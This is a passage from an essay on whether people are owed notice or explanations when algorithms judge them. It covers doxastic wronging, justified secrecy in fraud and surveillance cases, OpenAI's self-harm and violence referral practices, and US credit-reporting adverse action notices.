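Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, however, argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025), summarised by the research group MINT Research, that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An explanation is useful only if it is true and can be checked, and requiring this may make decisions less accurate when nobody can list the criteria in advance. A notice without an explanation largely avoids this problem, because an employer can truthfully tell someone that a system ranked them even if the employer doesn't know why it ranked them as it did.

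Vredenburgh's argument is also limited to public and private institutions that people can't avoid, such as the welfare system, and she leaves open exactly how much it requires in the labour market. An owner with one flat is hard to describe as a hierarchy, and Dana can avoid him, although she still has to rent from someone.

Rubel and colleagues start from autonomy, which they understand broadly as being able to live by one's own values, and they do not limit their argument to large institutions:

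1. Respecting people's autonomy means not denying them what they need to bring their values to bear on important parts of their lives.
2. People need information to act effectively, which the chapter calls practical agency, and to understand their own situation, which it calls cognitive agency.
3. Automated decision systems affect important parts of people's lives in ways that those people often can't see.
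4. People therefore have a claim to information about such systems, which good enough reasons can override.

A claim based on practical agency requires that the system has restricted what the person can do, that the restriction seriously affects an important part of their life, and that the information would help them correct or soften the effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is presented as judging things the person is responsible for, such as crimes. A claim based on cognitive agency requires only high stakes. Mikhail Arroyo's mother had such a claim even when it was too late to move him into her apartment, because she still had to make sense of what had happened.

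Rubel and colleagues argue that people can be owed information even when they can do nothing with it. They draw on Thomas Hill, who argued that even a kind lie, told to spare someone's feelings, wrongs them by distorting their view of their own life. They extend his argument from lies to withheld information. This is the weakest step, since people withhold information all the time, and Rubel and colleagues concede that nobody thwarts a person's agency by failing to send them healthy recipes. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report is in a different position, since he is responsible for the event she is trying to understand. But a duty to explain what one has caused is narrower than a general duty not to withhold information.

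Critics may also say that premise 4 covers far too much, because algorithms affect nearly everything. The chapter answers that song recommendations and driving directions don't restrict anyone in the relevant sense, though insurance premiums are a borderline case. Another objection is that most people would ignore the information. The chapter replies that doctors must tell patients the risks of a treatment, even though few patients refuse it after hearing them.

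Neither argument separates bare notice from explanation very sharply. The table does so for each of the interests involved.

| Interest | What bare notice provides | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing the rules (Vredenburgh) | Awareness that a system is in use | The proposed rules and the reasons for them |
| Planning around the rules (Vredenburgh) | Very little | The rules, and what people can do to satisfy them |
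| Holding decision-makers to account (Vredenburgh) | A reason to start asking questions | The rule applied and why it was appropriate |
| Limiting the damage (Rubel and colleagues) | A chance to act before the next application | The false record and where it came from |
| Correcting the record (Rubel and colleagues) | Somewhere to send a complaint | The record itself, and a company that has to fix it |
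| Understanding what happened (Rubel and colleagues) | The fact that a system was involved | The main factors and the system's limitations |

The value of a bare notice also depends on what the person already knows. After her experience with ChoicePoint, Catherine Taylor could guess what had happened as soon as an employer mentioned an automated background check, and she could ask for a second look. A use notice would help her even more, because she could send the employer an independent report before the check went wrong. Dana has never heard of her namesake, so a bare notice would help her much less.

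### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers think that a judgment can wrong a person before anyone acts on it, whereas the arguments above concern what people do with a judgment or fail to say about it. Doxastic wronging means wronging someone by what one believes about them. Basu and Schroeder (2018) note in *Doxastic Wronging* that Christians who use the Book of Common Prayer confess to sinning "in thought, word, and deed".

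In their main example, a man who has struggled with alcohol goes to a reception and is proud of not drinking. Somebody spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it and concludes that he has started drinking again. He feels wronged by her belief itself, even if she never mentions it or acts on it.

But her evidence was quite good. Basu and Schroeder answer this difficulty with a theory called moral encroachment, on which a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone. The smell of wine might justify believing that a stranger had been drinking, but not that a recovering alcoholic husband had. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) later separated moral encroachment, which concerns how much evidence justifies a belief, from the idea that beliefs can wrong people, which concerns the part beliefs play in relationships.

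Basu (2018) also argues in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* that a belief can wrong someone even when it is rational. An unjust world can supply real evidence for objectionable beliefs, and she thinks someone who follows that evidence may still wrong the people those beliefs are about. If Basu is right, an accurate statistical prediction about Dana could wrong her too.

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why it is puzzling that a belief could wrong someone. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, so they look like the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. And if the evidence was too weak, the believer has already made an ordinary mistake, so a moral objection adds nothing. They still think that beliefs can wrong people, because people have expectations about how others will think of them. Those expectations are clearest between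 spouses and friends, and it is doubtful how much of the same consideration a landlord owes to an applicant he has never met.

In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, although they allow that some related claims can be defended. For example, one might say that a wife should have asked her husband before making up her mind, but this is a complaint about her conduct rather than her belief.

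In *Belief, blame, and inquiry*, Z Quanbeck defends the idea of doxastic wronging, that a belief can itself wrong someone, by distinguishing belief from credence, or degree of confidence. Someone who is 70% confident can keep investigating, but forming a belief means treating the question as settled, perhaps too early. A belief can also amount to blaming someone. A score such as "71% likely to fall behind on the rent" looks much more like a credence than a belief, so on this account the number itself would not wrong Dana. The owner might wrong her by reading it and concluding that she was a bad tenant.

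Notice would not cure a wrong of this kind. The husband in the example can see from his wife's expression what she believes, and knowing it does nothing to remove the injury. An owner who told Dana "I think you're the sort of person who gets evicted" would still think it. He would have to give up the belief, or not form it until he had better grounds. Asking her "was this you?" would be much more useful. That question is a judgment notice of a sort, but it works because he hasn't yet made up his mind.

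### The parity objection

People judge one another silently every day. Parents choose a babysitter after a ten-minute chat, and homeowners turn down a lodger because something about him seemed off. Neither the babysitters nor the lodger can demand a report, and most people would find such a demand absurd. This gives rise to an objection to all of the arguments above:

1. People who silently judge others, even on important matters, usually owe them no notice.
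2. A judgment does not come to require notice merely because an AI system helped to make it.
3. People who judge others with the help of AI therefore usually owe them no notice either.

Premise 1 has a lot in its favor. People are entitled to their private opinions, and having to disclose them would be a heavy burden on friendship, dating and ordinary caution. Many of the disclosures would also be cruel. Silent human judgments can be worse than an assistant's, because people are biased, forgetful and easily swayed by superficial things such as a firm handshake. If only the users of AI had to give notice, some owners would go back to relying on gut feeling, and applicants might be no better off.

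The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman defend something close to premise 1 for employers and lenders. They ask whether an employer wrongs applicants by choosing on an arbitrary basis, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they conclude that the complaint amounts to saying the employer pursues its own goals badly. This is foolish of the employer, but applicants have no right to an efficient employer. They do have a complaint if the employer discriminates by race or sex, or breaks a promise about how it will choose.

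Vredenburgh accepts premise 2. She points out that a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm, and her argument applies to both. She would deny premise 1 for powerful institutions that people can't avoid, whether or not they use AI. This answers the objection for a welfare agency, but not for the babysitter and probably not for the small landlord.

Anyone who rejects premise 2 has to find a difference that matters. Rubel and colleagues suggest that people have long practice understanding other people and their failings but little sense of how algorithms go wrong. Dana might guess that an owner disliked her dog, but not that a search had mixed her up with someone else. But the owner's brother-in-law could have made the same mix-up from memory, and she would not have guessed that either.

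**Scale.** One AI system can assess millions of people, while a parent hiring a babysitter assesses only a few. This difference proves little by itself. If a million homeowners each misjudged one lodger, there would be a million mistakes, but by the objection's reasoning each homeowner would be within their rights. Scale matters mainly because a party that judges very many people has more power over them. This is Vredenburgh's reason, and it would also apply to an organisation with thousands of human clerks.

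**Permanence.** A stored judgment can resurface unchanged years after a person would have forgotten it. ChoicePoint would have gone on attaching the Illinois woman's charge to Catherine Taylor whenever someone ordered another instant report. But users can delete their chats, and a landlord can keep a notebook of bad tenants and show it to his friends without any AI. Permanence is a good reason to give notice of judgments that someone stores and shares, and AI makes storing and sharing them easier.

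Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject any given person is one in 100,000, so almost certainly no one is rejected by all five. If all five use the same software and it treats each person the same way every time, there are still 500 wrongful rejections in total, but they fall on just 100 people, each rejected by every employer.

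Creel and Hellman think the moral problem arises when the same arbitrary error shuts people out of many opportunities. They note that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies have used the same automated system to screen candidates. Separate products can also share errors if companies train them on the same data. Machine learning systems tend to pick up accidental patterns. For example, a program for detecting pneumonia in lung scans learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. Patients who came by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia, so the program looked accurate until someone tried it in another hospital. A hiring system might learn to reject graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be poor employees. If every employer used a system with this flaw, those graduates couldn't find work anywhere.

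This is the best of the replies, because silent human judgments rarely have this effect. Employers' odd tastes usually differ, so someone rejected by one for wearing brown shoelaces can apply to another. The main exception is widely shared prejudice, and few people think employers are entitled to that.

The reply supports notice only indirectly. Creel and Hellman want to break up the pattern, for instance by choosing at random among several equally good models for each decision. That would help the rejected graduates more than a letter would, because they did go to that college and have nothing to correct. Their argument also doesn't depend on the shared system being arbitrary. Shutting someone out of a whole field needs a justification even when the software predicts well, and an employer's profit may not be enough.

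Notice helps more when a shared error concerns a fact about one person. If a thousand other owners use the same assistant, many of them may find the same eviction record and wrongly attribute it to Dana. A single message could prompt her to have the record clarified at its source, or to explain the mix-up in every application. Only the vendor could see the pattern, so it would be harsh to blame any one owner for it.

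The parity objection also does not account for how people treat serious accusations. Suppose a neighbour, rather than an assistant, had told the owner that Dana had been evicted from her last home. Most people would think the owner ought to ask Dana about it before turning her down, because the claim is specific, damaging and second-hand, and she could easily show that it was false. Premise 1 is true of hunches, tastes and first impressions, which nobody can refute and which are rarely worth reporting. If the owner had preferred another applicant because they got on well at the viewing, he would not owe Dana an explanation. The eviction record is closer to the neighbour's story, so he should ask her about it whether he heard of it from a neighbour or an assistant.

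## When silence is justified

The owner loses nothing by asking Dana about the eviction, since she can't erase a court record. But if the assistant suspected her of forging her payslips, telling her could be a mistake, because a forger who learned of the suspicion could send better forgeries. Banks and platforms keep quiet about fraud checks for the same reason. Others argue that people would game the system if they knew about it, or that the news would hurt them. These can all be good reasons to delay a notice or leave out details, but they don't by themselves justify never telling the person.

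### Warning a suspect

When US banks detect a possible crime such as money laundering, they must file a suspicious activity report with the government. The US Code (2013) forbids the bank, its staff and its contractors to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, and it places a similar ban on officials who know of it. FinCEN (2010), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, describes them as generally "unproven reports of possible violations". The statute also shields banks from liability for failing to notify the customer (Wolters Kluwer, *Liability shield*).

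A money launderer who learned he had been reported could move the money, shred the paperwork or threaten the clerk who filed the report. This risk justifies silence at first, but only if the suspect could exploit the warning and somebody is actually investigating. For example, an owner who has rejected an applicant over her payslips and doesn't plan to check them or call the police has no investigation to protect.

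The American ban on telling customers they have been reported has no end date. If a bank reported a customer in 2010 because its software misread her house sale, it still can't tell her in 2026, even if investigators dropped the matter within a week. Defenders of the ban can say that investigations sometimes take years, and that bank staff report more freely if the customer will never find out. They can also say that banks have to stay silent with every customer, because if a bank could reassure those it hadn't reported, anyone who asked and got no answer would know they had been reported.

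The length of investigations supports a long delay before banks notify customers. The worry about uniform silence applies only when customers can ask whether they were reported. If banks instead wrote automatically to each reported customer five years after the case closed, a customer who heard nothing couldn't tell whether the bank had never reported him or the case was still open. The point about bank staff is harder to answer, although a letter could leave out their names.

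European human rights law has developed something closer to deferred notice. In 1968 West Germany passed a law that let the authorities open mail and tap phones to protect the state. Five German lawyers objected that the authorities didn't always have to tell people afterwards. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1970 that officials must inform the person once they can do so without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. The lawyers still took their case, *Klass v. Germany*, to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided it in 1978.

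The European Court of Human Rights accepted that people have little chance of going to court over surveillance they don't know about, but it refused to require notice in every case. The court reasoned that a threat can outlast a phone tap by decades, and that notifying the target might reveal how the intelligence services work or who their agents are. It therefore found no breach of the rights of the lawyers who brought the case.

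The judges reached this result partly because a parliamentary board that included the opposition and an independent commission supervised the surveillance on the target's behalf. Anyone who suspected a tap could complain to the commission, though the judges admitted that such remedies were limited. They also let the lawyers bring the case without proving that anyone had listened to their calls. In the TransUnion case, by contrast, the US Supreme Court counted it against people that they hadn't shown they knew about the alerts in their files.

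The European Court of Human Rights kept both parts of this compromise in later cases. In *Gabriele Weber and Cesar Richard Saravia v. Germany* (2006), it repeated that the authorities should inform people as soon as this would no longer jeopardise the surveillance. The next year it ruled against Bulgaria, which had no provision for telling people and few outside checks. But in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010) it accepted a system without notice, largely because anyone who suspected interception could complain to a special tribunal without first proving it. Under this approach, the authorities may postpone notice, and they may sometimes omit it if an independent body will investigate complaints based only on suspicion.

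Private fraud checks often have neither safeguard. A platform can keep a flag on an account for years with no review date and no outside check. A platform that uses the German argument to justify silence should also accept its conditions. The owner in Dana's case could easily do this by phoning her employer to verify the payslips, which might take an afternoon, and then telling her what he had checked.

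Exempting whole categories of system is harder to defend on these grounds. AKOS's *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian communications regulator, explains an EU duty, applicable since August 2026, to tell people about such systems before exposure or at the first interaction. The duty doesn't cover systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. Yet a sign in a railway station that says "cameras here estimate your age" would tell a suspect very little about any particular investigation. The case for not telling people that a system is in use is therefore usually weaker than the case for not telling one person that it has flagged them.

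### Most flagged people are innocent

The word "suspect" suggests someone who probably did it. That can be badly wrong when offenders are rare, even if the software is good.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. Its software flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. About 92% of the 10,890 flagged customers are therefore innocent. The bank is still right to investigate, because a flagged customer is about 83 times as likely to be a fraudster as a customer picked at random (8.3% against 0.1%). Not telling flagged customers helps the bank catch the 900 fraudsters, but it also leaves about eleven times as many innocent people unaware that they were flagged.

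| Group | Number | If the bank gives notice at once | If it gives notice after investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters with a flag | 900 | They have time to move the money | It makes little difference |
| Innocent people with a flag | 9,990 | They can explain, though some will be alarmed | They can clear their record, perhaps too late for a loan |
| Fraudsters the software missed | 100 | They hear nothing and may conclude they are safe | They hear nothing, but can't be sure for some time |
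| Everyone else | 989,010 | They hear nothing | They hear nothing |

If customers know that the bank writes promptly to everyone it flags, the 100 fraudsters whom the software missed can infer that they haven't been flagged when no letter arrives.

Whether to notify people immediately depends on how much it helps an innocent person and how much it damages the case against a guilty one. With these numbers, silence does more good only if the harm from warning one fraudster is at least 11 times the benefit of telling one innocent person (9,990 ÷ 900 ≈ 11.1). The harm could plausibly be that large in terrorist financing cases, but probably not when a shop's software flags customers for returning too many clothes.

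A judging party has a better case for keeping quiet after a careful human review than after a raw alert from its software, at least while it is still investigating. Suppose reviewers clear 95% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the fraudsters under suspicion. About 500 innocent people and 810 fraudsters remain, so only 38% of those still under suspicion are innocent. Silence is then better even if the harm of warning a fraudster is somewhat smaller than the benefit of telling an innocent person.

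The bank no longer has that excuse for the 9,490 or so people whom the reviewers cleared. If the bank deleted the flag and it never affected anything, a letter would mostly worry them. If the bank held up their payments or kept the flag on file, they have something to put right and should be told.

Silence also loses much of its benefit once the bank acts on a flag, because a customer whose card stops working knows that something is wrong. A fraudster can guess the reason, while an innocent customer may spend a week on the phone trying to find out. Withholding the reason at that point mainly hurts the innocent customer, although it may still be worth withholding the details of the evidence.

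### Gaming the rule

Another worry is that people who know how a system works will game it. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*. In the basic model, the decider announces a rule, and people then change their features, which are the facts about them that the rule uses. They do so if a favourable result is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. The model treats these changes as cosmetic. For example, an applicant might raise her credit score in a way that makes her no more likely to repay.

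Suppose a lender scores applicants out of 100, and the people who would repay are those whose honest score is 60 or more. With little effort, anyone can use tricks to raise their score by up to 10 points. If the lender announces a pass mark of 60, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more gets a loan, including people who will default. If it foresees the tricks and announces a pass mark of 70, only people with an honest score of 60 or more can reach it. The lender then makes no mistakes, though good applicants with honest scores in the sixties have to waste some effort on tricks.

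Suppose the lender keeps its pass mark of 70 secret. An applicant with an honest score of 62 hears from a friend that 65 is enough, adds three points and is turned down. Another applicant has 65, believes the pass mark is 80 and doesn't try. The lender has lost two good customers by hiding its rule.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of loss the "price of opacity". It is the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. The paper gives a sufficient condition for this difference to be above zero, in which case it recommends transparency.

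The reasoning behind such a condition is simple counting. Suppose the published rule gets 5% of applicants wrong, and hiding it would change the result for 15% of them. When the only possible results are yes and no, each change either fixes a mistake or creates one. At best, the changes fix all of the 5% and create mistakes for the other 10%, so the lender's error rate rises from 5% to at least 10%. In general, hiding the rule makes the lender less accurate if doing so changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong.

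This result assumes that the lender uses a rule designed for people who know it, that applicants learn something about the hidden rule but not everything, and that the changes they make don't turn them into better borrowers. (In practice some people respond by paying their bills on time, which a lender should welcome.) If applicants learned nothing and didn't try to guess, the lender could set a secret pass mark of 60 and judge everyone correctly, and no one would waste any effort. The damage occurs when applicants know part of the rule. This is probably true of credit rules, since people compare notes and pay for advice, but a lender that knew how much had leaked might design a better secret rule. The result shows that secrecy can leave the decider worse off, but not how often it does.

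*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers a decision-maker who keeps updating the rule. People don't see the current version, so they respond to a mixture of earlier ones. Here too, withholding the rule can lead to more mistakes.

Even a lender with an excellent reason to hide its rule can usually reveal that it has made a judgment, as SCHUFA did when it told OQ her score. The owner could tell Dana about the eviction record without saying how many points it took off her score. She couldn't use this to cheat, because she would learn at most that landlords count evictions against applicants.

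Notices can reveal the rule behind a judgment to people who can try repeatedly. A spammer with a thousand accounts could change one thing at a time, see which accounts draw a notice and work out the rule. A platform might reasonably send vague or delayed notices to new, unverified accounts for this reason. The same risk would be a weak justification for a landlord, whose applicants mostly apply once, or for an employer who sees a few applications a year from the same person.

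Gaming is therefore mainly a reason to leave details out of a notice, and which details to leave out depends on how easily people can fake them. A shop can safely tell a customer that it flagged an unpaid bill, because the obvious way to clear the flag is to pay the bill. But if it says that it flags orders above $500, fraudsters will place orders for $499.

### Bad news about health

Sometimes the reason for silence is to spare the person's feelings, for example when hospital software predicts that a patient is likely to develop dementia or is at high risk of suicide. Doctors used to withhold bad news fairly freely if they thought it would harm the patient, which was called therapeutic privilege. The American Medical Association's code of ethics now calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when the patient can't make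 an informed decision. It still lets doctors break the news gradually and ask patients how much they want to hear.

To justify silence, a hospital would have to show that the news itself would do serious harm and that breaking it more gently wouldn't help. People often cope better than doctors fear. In the REVEAL trial, published in 2009, researchers tested adult children of Alzheimer's patients for a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. Over the following year, those who learned their result were on average no more anxious or depressed than those who didn't. But they had volunteered and received counselling, so the trial is weak evidence of how someone would react to an unexpected message from an app.

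Some people would also rather not know, particularly if no treatment exists. The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine recognises a patient's wish not to be informed. A hospital can respect that wish by asking patients beforehand whether they want to hear the results. It has to ask everyone, because asking only the patients with bad results would reveal those results. A use notice works well here because it lets patients decide whether to hear the judgment.

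Letting people choose whether to be told works less well for suicide predictions, because the hospital can't wait for them to decide. These predictions are also mostly false alarms. Suppose software flags 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 patients, and six of those flagged will die by suicide within a year. A letter that says "our system rates you a high suicide risk" would frighten many of the other 994 for nothing, and might be worse for the six.

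A clinician can instead phone the patient and ask how things are going. Similarly, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a statistical model identifies the patients at highest risk, and a clinician reviews their care and contacts them. The caller could begin with "something in your records made us want to check on you", which is true and much kinder than giving a percentile. If the patient asks what it was, the caller should answer honestly, since a lie would damage the trust the call depends on.

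OpenAI tells some ChatGPT users about a self-harm flag before a person has reviewed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI then aims to have trained reviewers decide within an hour whether to send the alert. The alert tells the contact that self-harm came up but doesn't include the chat.

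These users chose the feature and the contact, so the warning is unlikely to be a complete shock. The warning also gives them a chance to call the friend themselves. But some may stop confiding in ChatGPT when they see it, including people who have told nobody else.

Protecting someone's feelings is a believable reason for silence only when whoever made the judgment is trying to help that person. A life insurer that charges a man more because it predicts he will develop dementia can't justify hiding the prediction by citing his peace of mind, because it is already using the prediction against him, whether or not he knows. The insurer could still let him choose between hearing the details and having them sent to his doctor.

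### When a chatbot's maker suspects its user

Chatbot companies face all of these problems at once. A violent message might come from a novelist, a person in crisis or someone planning an attack.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flagged accounts and conversations. Automated systems flag them, and trained staff read them in context. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts may get an alert about possible acute distress, but they get no access to the conversations. If staff see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, but it does not promise to tell the user, either then or later.

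OpenAI has a different rule for when the authorities request user data. In its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell users before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this. It can also withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. When a legal ban on notice expires, OpenAI notifies the user. This is close to the German model and applies even if the user is under investigation for a serious crime.

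OpenAI makes no such promise to users it reports on its own initiative, even though no court or police officer has first found a reason to look into them. An emergency can justify not telling a user at first, but it can't justify never telling someone whom the police quickly cleared.

It is also hard to tell how many people this affects. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 requests for content, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. It gives no figure for OpenAI's own referrals to the police over planned violence.

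In 2026 those referrals became the subject of a bitter dispute. On 10 February an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and a teacher at the local school, before killing herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company had banned it the previous June. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen staff reviewed what she had written. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported that they considered telling the police and decided against it.

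Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not referred the attacker's account to the police because staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the attacker had later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because people don't always mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new criteria it would have referred the first account.

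The families give a different account. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes seven lawsuits filed in April. One alleges that OpenAI's safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management chose to close the account instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised to the town the week before for not alerting the police. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports later lawsuits claiming that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the recommendations to alert police, which OpenAI denies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued in California.

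Most of this argument concerns what OpenAI owed the town, but a ban is also a kind of notice to the user. The attacker could tell from the ban that OpenAI objected to something she had done, while nobody who could have stopped her knew anything. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, she then carried on with other accounts. Warning a suspect carries this risk, and in this case no investigation was under way.

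If OpenAI had called the police and banned her at once, she might have guessed that someone was looking into her. But if it had left her account open, her conversations with ChatGPT about guns might have continued. A company in that position probably has to ask the police which option they prefer, and tell the user nothing until they answer.

Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that the law should require companies to report such cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was doubtful. He said it is often unclear what makes someone commit an atrocity, and he worried that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. The base-rate example somewhat supports his caution. Planned attacks are much rarer than fraud, so looser criteria will lead companies to report many more people who would never have hurt anyone, and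 each of them may get a visit from armed police.

Some people reported to the police over threatening messages may not have written them. Futurism raised the possibility that someone could impersonate another person and make violent threats to ChatGPT to get that person raided. If the police look into it quietly and do nothing, the victim may never find out that a company and a police force hold a record of threats in their name. Telling the victim afterwards would let them deny writing the messages, which nobody else is in a good position to do.

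Under Canada's proposed Bill C-34, a new commission would issue guidelines on when online services should notify the national police about content that may signal a deadly attack, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* adds that chatbot services would have to disclose their thresholds for reporting in a crisis. That would amount to a use notice, and it would be useful because people would know that some conversations can reach the police. But publishing a very precise threshold would help people evade it. If a company announced that it reports only users who name a target, a careful planner would leave out the target. A general description with a few examples would tell ordinary users nearly as much.

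Neither provision would tell a particular user that a company had reported them. OpenAI could do so by extending its rule on government requests to cover referrals, so that users would be told once telling them no longer put anyone at risk. OpenAI would find it hard to know when that is, because the police may never tell it how the case ended. It could therefore write to the user after a fixed period, such as six months, unless the police asked for more time or its own staff still saw a danger to someone. A person in a mental health crisis might need to hear about the referral from a doctor or a relative instead.

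## Adverse action notices in credit and consumer reporting

American companies have had to tell people about damaging credit reports since 1971. Before then, credit bureaus and investigation companies kept largely secret files on tens of millions of people and sold them to lenders, insurers and employers. Investigators asked neighbours how much a person drank, whom they slept with and whether they kept a tidy house. Buyers usually had to promise not to show a report to its subject, so a man who couldn't get insurance might never learn that a neighbour had called him a drunk. Senator William Proxmire, who led the campaign for a law, complained of malicious gossip, computer errors and mix-ups between people with similar names.

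Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in October 1970. The Act let consumer reporting companies keep collecting and selling information. Its stated purpose, in the text on Access Reports, was to meet "the needs of commerce" in a way that was also "fair and equitable to the consumer", and much of that fairness depends on notifying consumers.

### From refusal to dispute

The FCRA, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies only if there is a *consumer reporting agency*, a business or nonprofit cooperative that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply consumer reports to others. A *consumer report* is any communication from such an agency, even a spoken one, that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of living and is used, or meant to be used, to help decide whether they are eligible for credit, insurance,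 a job or certain other things. The list on govinfo includes a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the person initiated, which covers applications for a flat.

Suppose Dana's owner had bought a report from a tenant screening company, and the report contained her namesake's eviction. The main notice duty is in section 1681m of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and it would work like this:

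1. **The trigger.** The owner takes an "adverse action" based at least partly on the report. The term covers refusing someone a job or insurance, and also any "determination" against a person's interests in connection with an application they made. Quietly moving on to the next applicant probably counts, so he couldn't easily escape by saying that he never turned her down.
2. **The sender.** The owner has to notify Dana himself. The duty falls on any "person" who takes such an action, with no exemption for someone who has only one flat to let.
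3. **The contents.** He must tell her about the adverse action and give her the screening company's name, address and telephone number. He must add that the company didn't make the decision and can't explain it. If he used a credit score, he must disclose the score and the main factors that hurt it.
4. **The free report.** He must also tell her that she has 60 days to ask the company for a free copy of her report.
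5. **The dispute.** Finally, he must tell her that she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The company then normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever turns out to be wrong or impossible to verify. If Dana asks, it must also send the correction to others who recently received the report.

The flat would probably be gone by the end of this process, but the eviction would no longer count against Dana when she applied for the next one. The process can fail at any step. An owner who doesn't know about the law won't send the notice, and Dana may not read it or may not bother to reply.

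The same section requires notice of some favourable judgments. A lender that uses credit files to choose who gets an offer must tell the recipients that it used their files and that they met its criteria. They can then opt out of such offers. If a lender approves a loan but, because of a credit report, gives the borrower noticeably worse terms than many other customers get, it must also notify the borrower.

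### Why the user of the report has to send it

Only the owner knows both that a report exists and what he did after reading it, since the screening company rarely learns who got the flat. His duty is easy to meet because he doesn't have to work out whether the eviction is really Dana's. He gives Dana the screening company's name, its phone number and some standard wording. The company does the checking because it holds the file and may sell it again.

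The required statement that the agency can't explain the decision fits this division of labour. SCHUFA used much the same argument to avoid explaining its score to OQ. Under the FCRA, however, the agency must still show people their files and investigate their disputes.

This arrangement is weak because the owner gains nothing by sending the notice and Dana can't easily tell that he should have. Most courts have also held that she couldn't sue him for this failure, because a 2003 amendment left enforcement of the section to public officials. A federal agency seems unlikely to pursue the owner of a single flat over one missing notice. Even if it did, an owner who maintained reasonable procedures for complying isn't liable for an occasional slip.

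The credit reporting agency could instead write to people whenever something damaging entered their file, which would be a judgment notice. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study this idea, along with a proposal to give people who had been refused credit the same report that the lender saw. The second idea matters because someone who requests her own file usually supplies her full name, date of birth and Social Security number, while a lender may have searched with less information. Dana could therefore receive a clean file even though the lender's report included her namesake's debts.

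The law that ordered the study contained a weak version of the first idea. A bank that reports negative information to a nationwide credit bureau must tell the customer, but it can comply by saying beforehand, in a single line, that it may report late payments.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Dana can learn from an FCRA notice where to look for a mistake, but not why the lender refused her. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires lenders to give reasons. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating and added this requirement in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which contrasts useful reasons, such as a recent change of job, with just telling applicants that they don't meet the lender's standards.

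The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to respond to a completed application within 30 days. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give the applicant its specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. These rules apply whether the lender used a credit report, an AI system or a loan officer's intuition. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Unlike a tenant who never gets an FCRA notice, an applicant can sue a lender that breaks these rules.

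Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may do all this orally. A similar allowance would suit Dana's owner, who could give his reasons over the phone in two minutes.

Suppose Dana applies for a car loan and the lender finds her namesake's unpaid debts in her credit report. A combined notice, shortened here, might read:

> Dear Dana,
>
> We are unable to offer you the $9,000 car loan you applied for on 2 March.
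>
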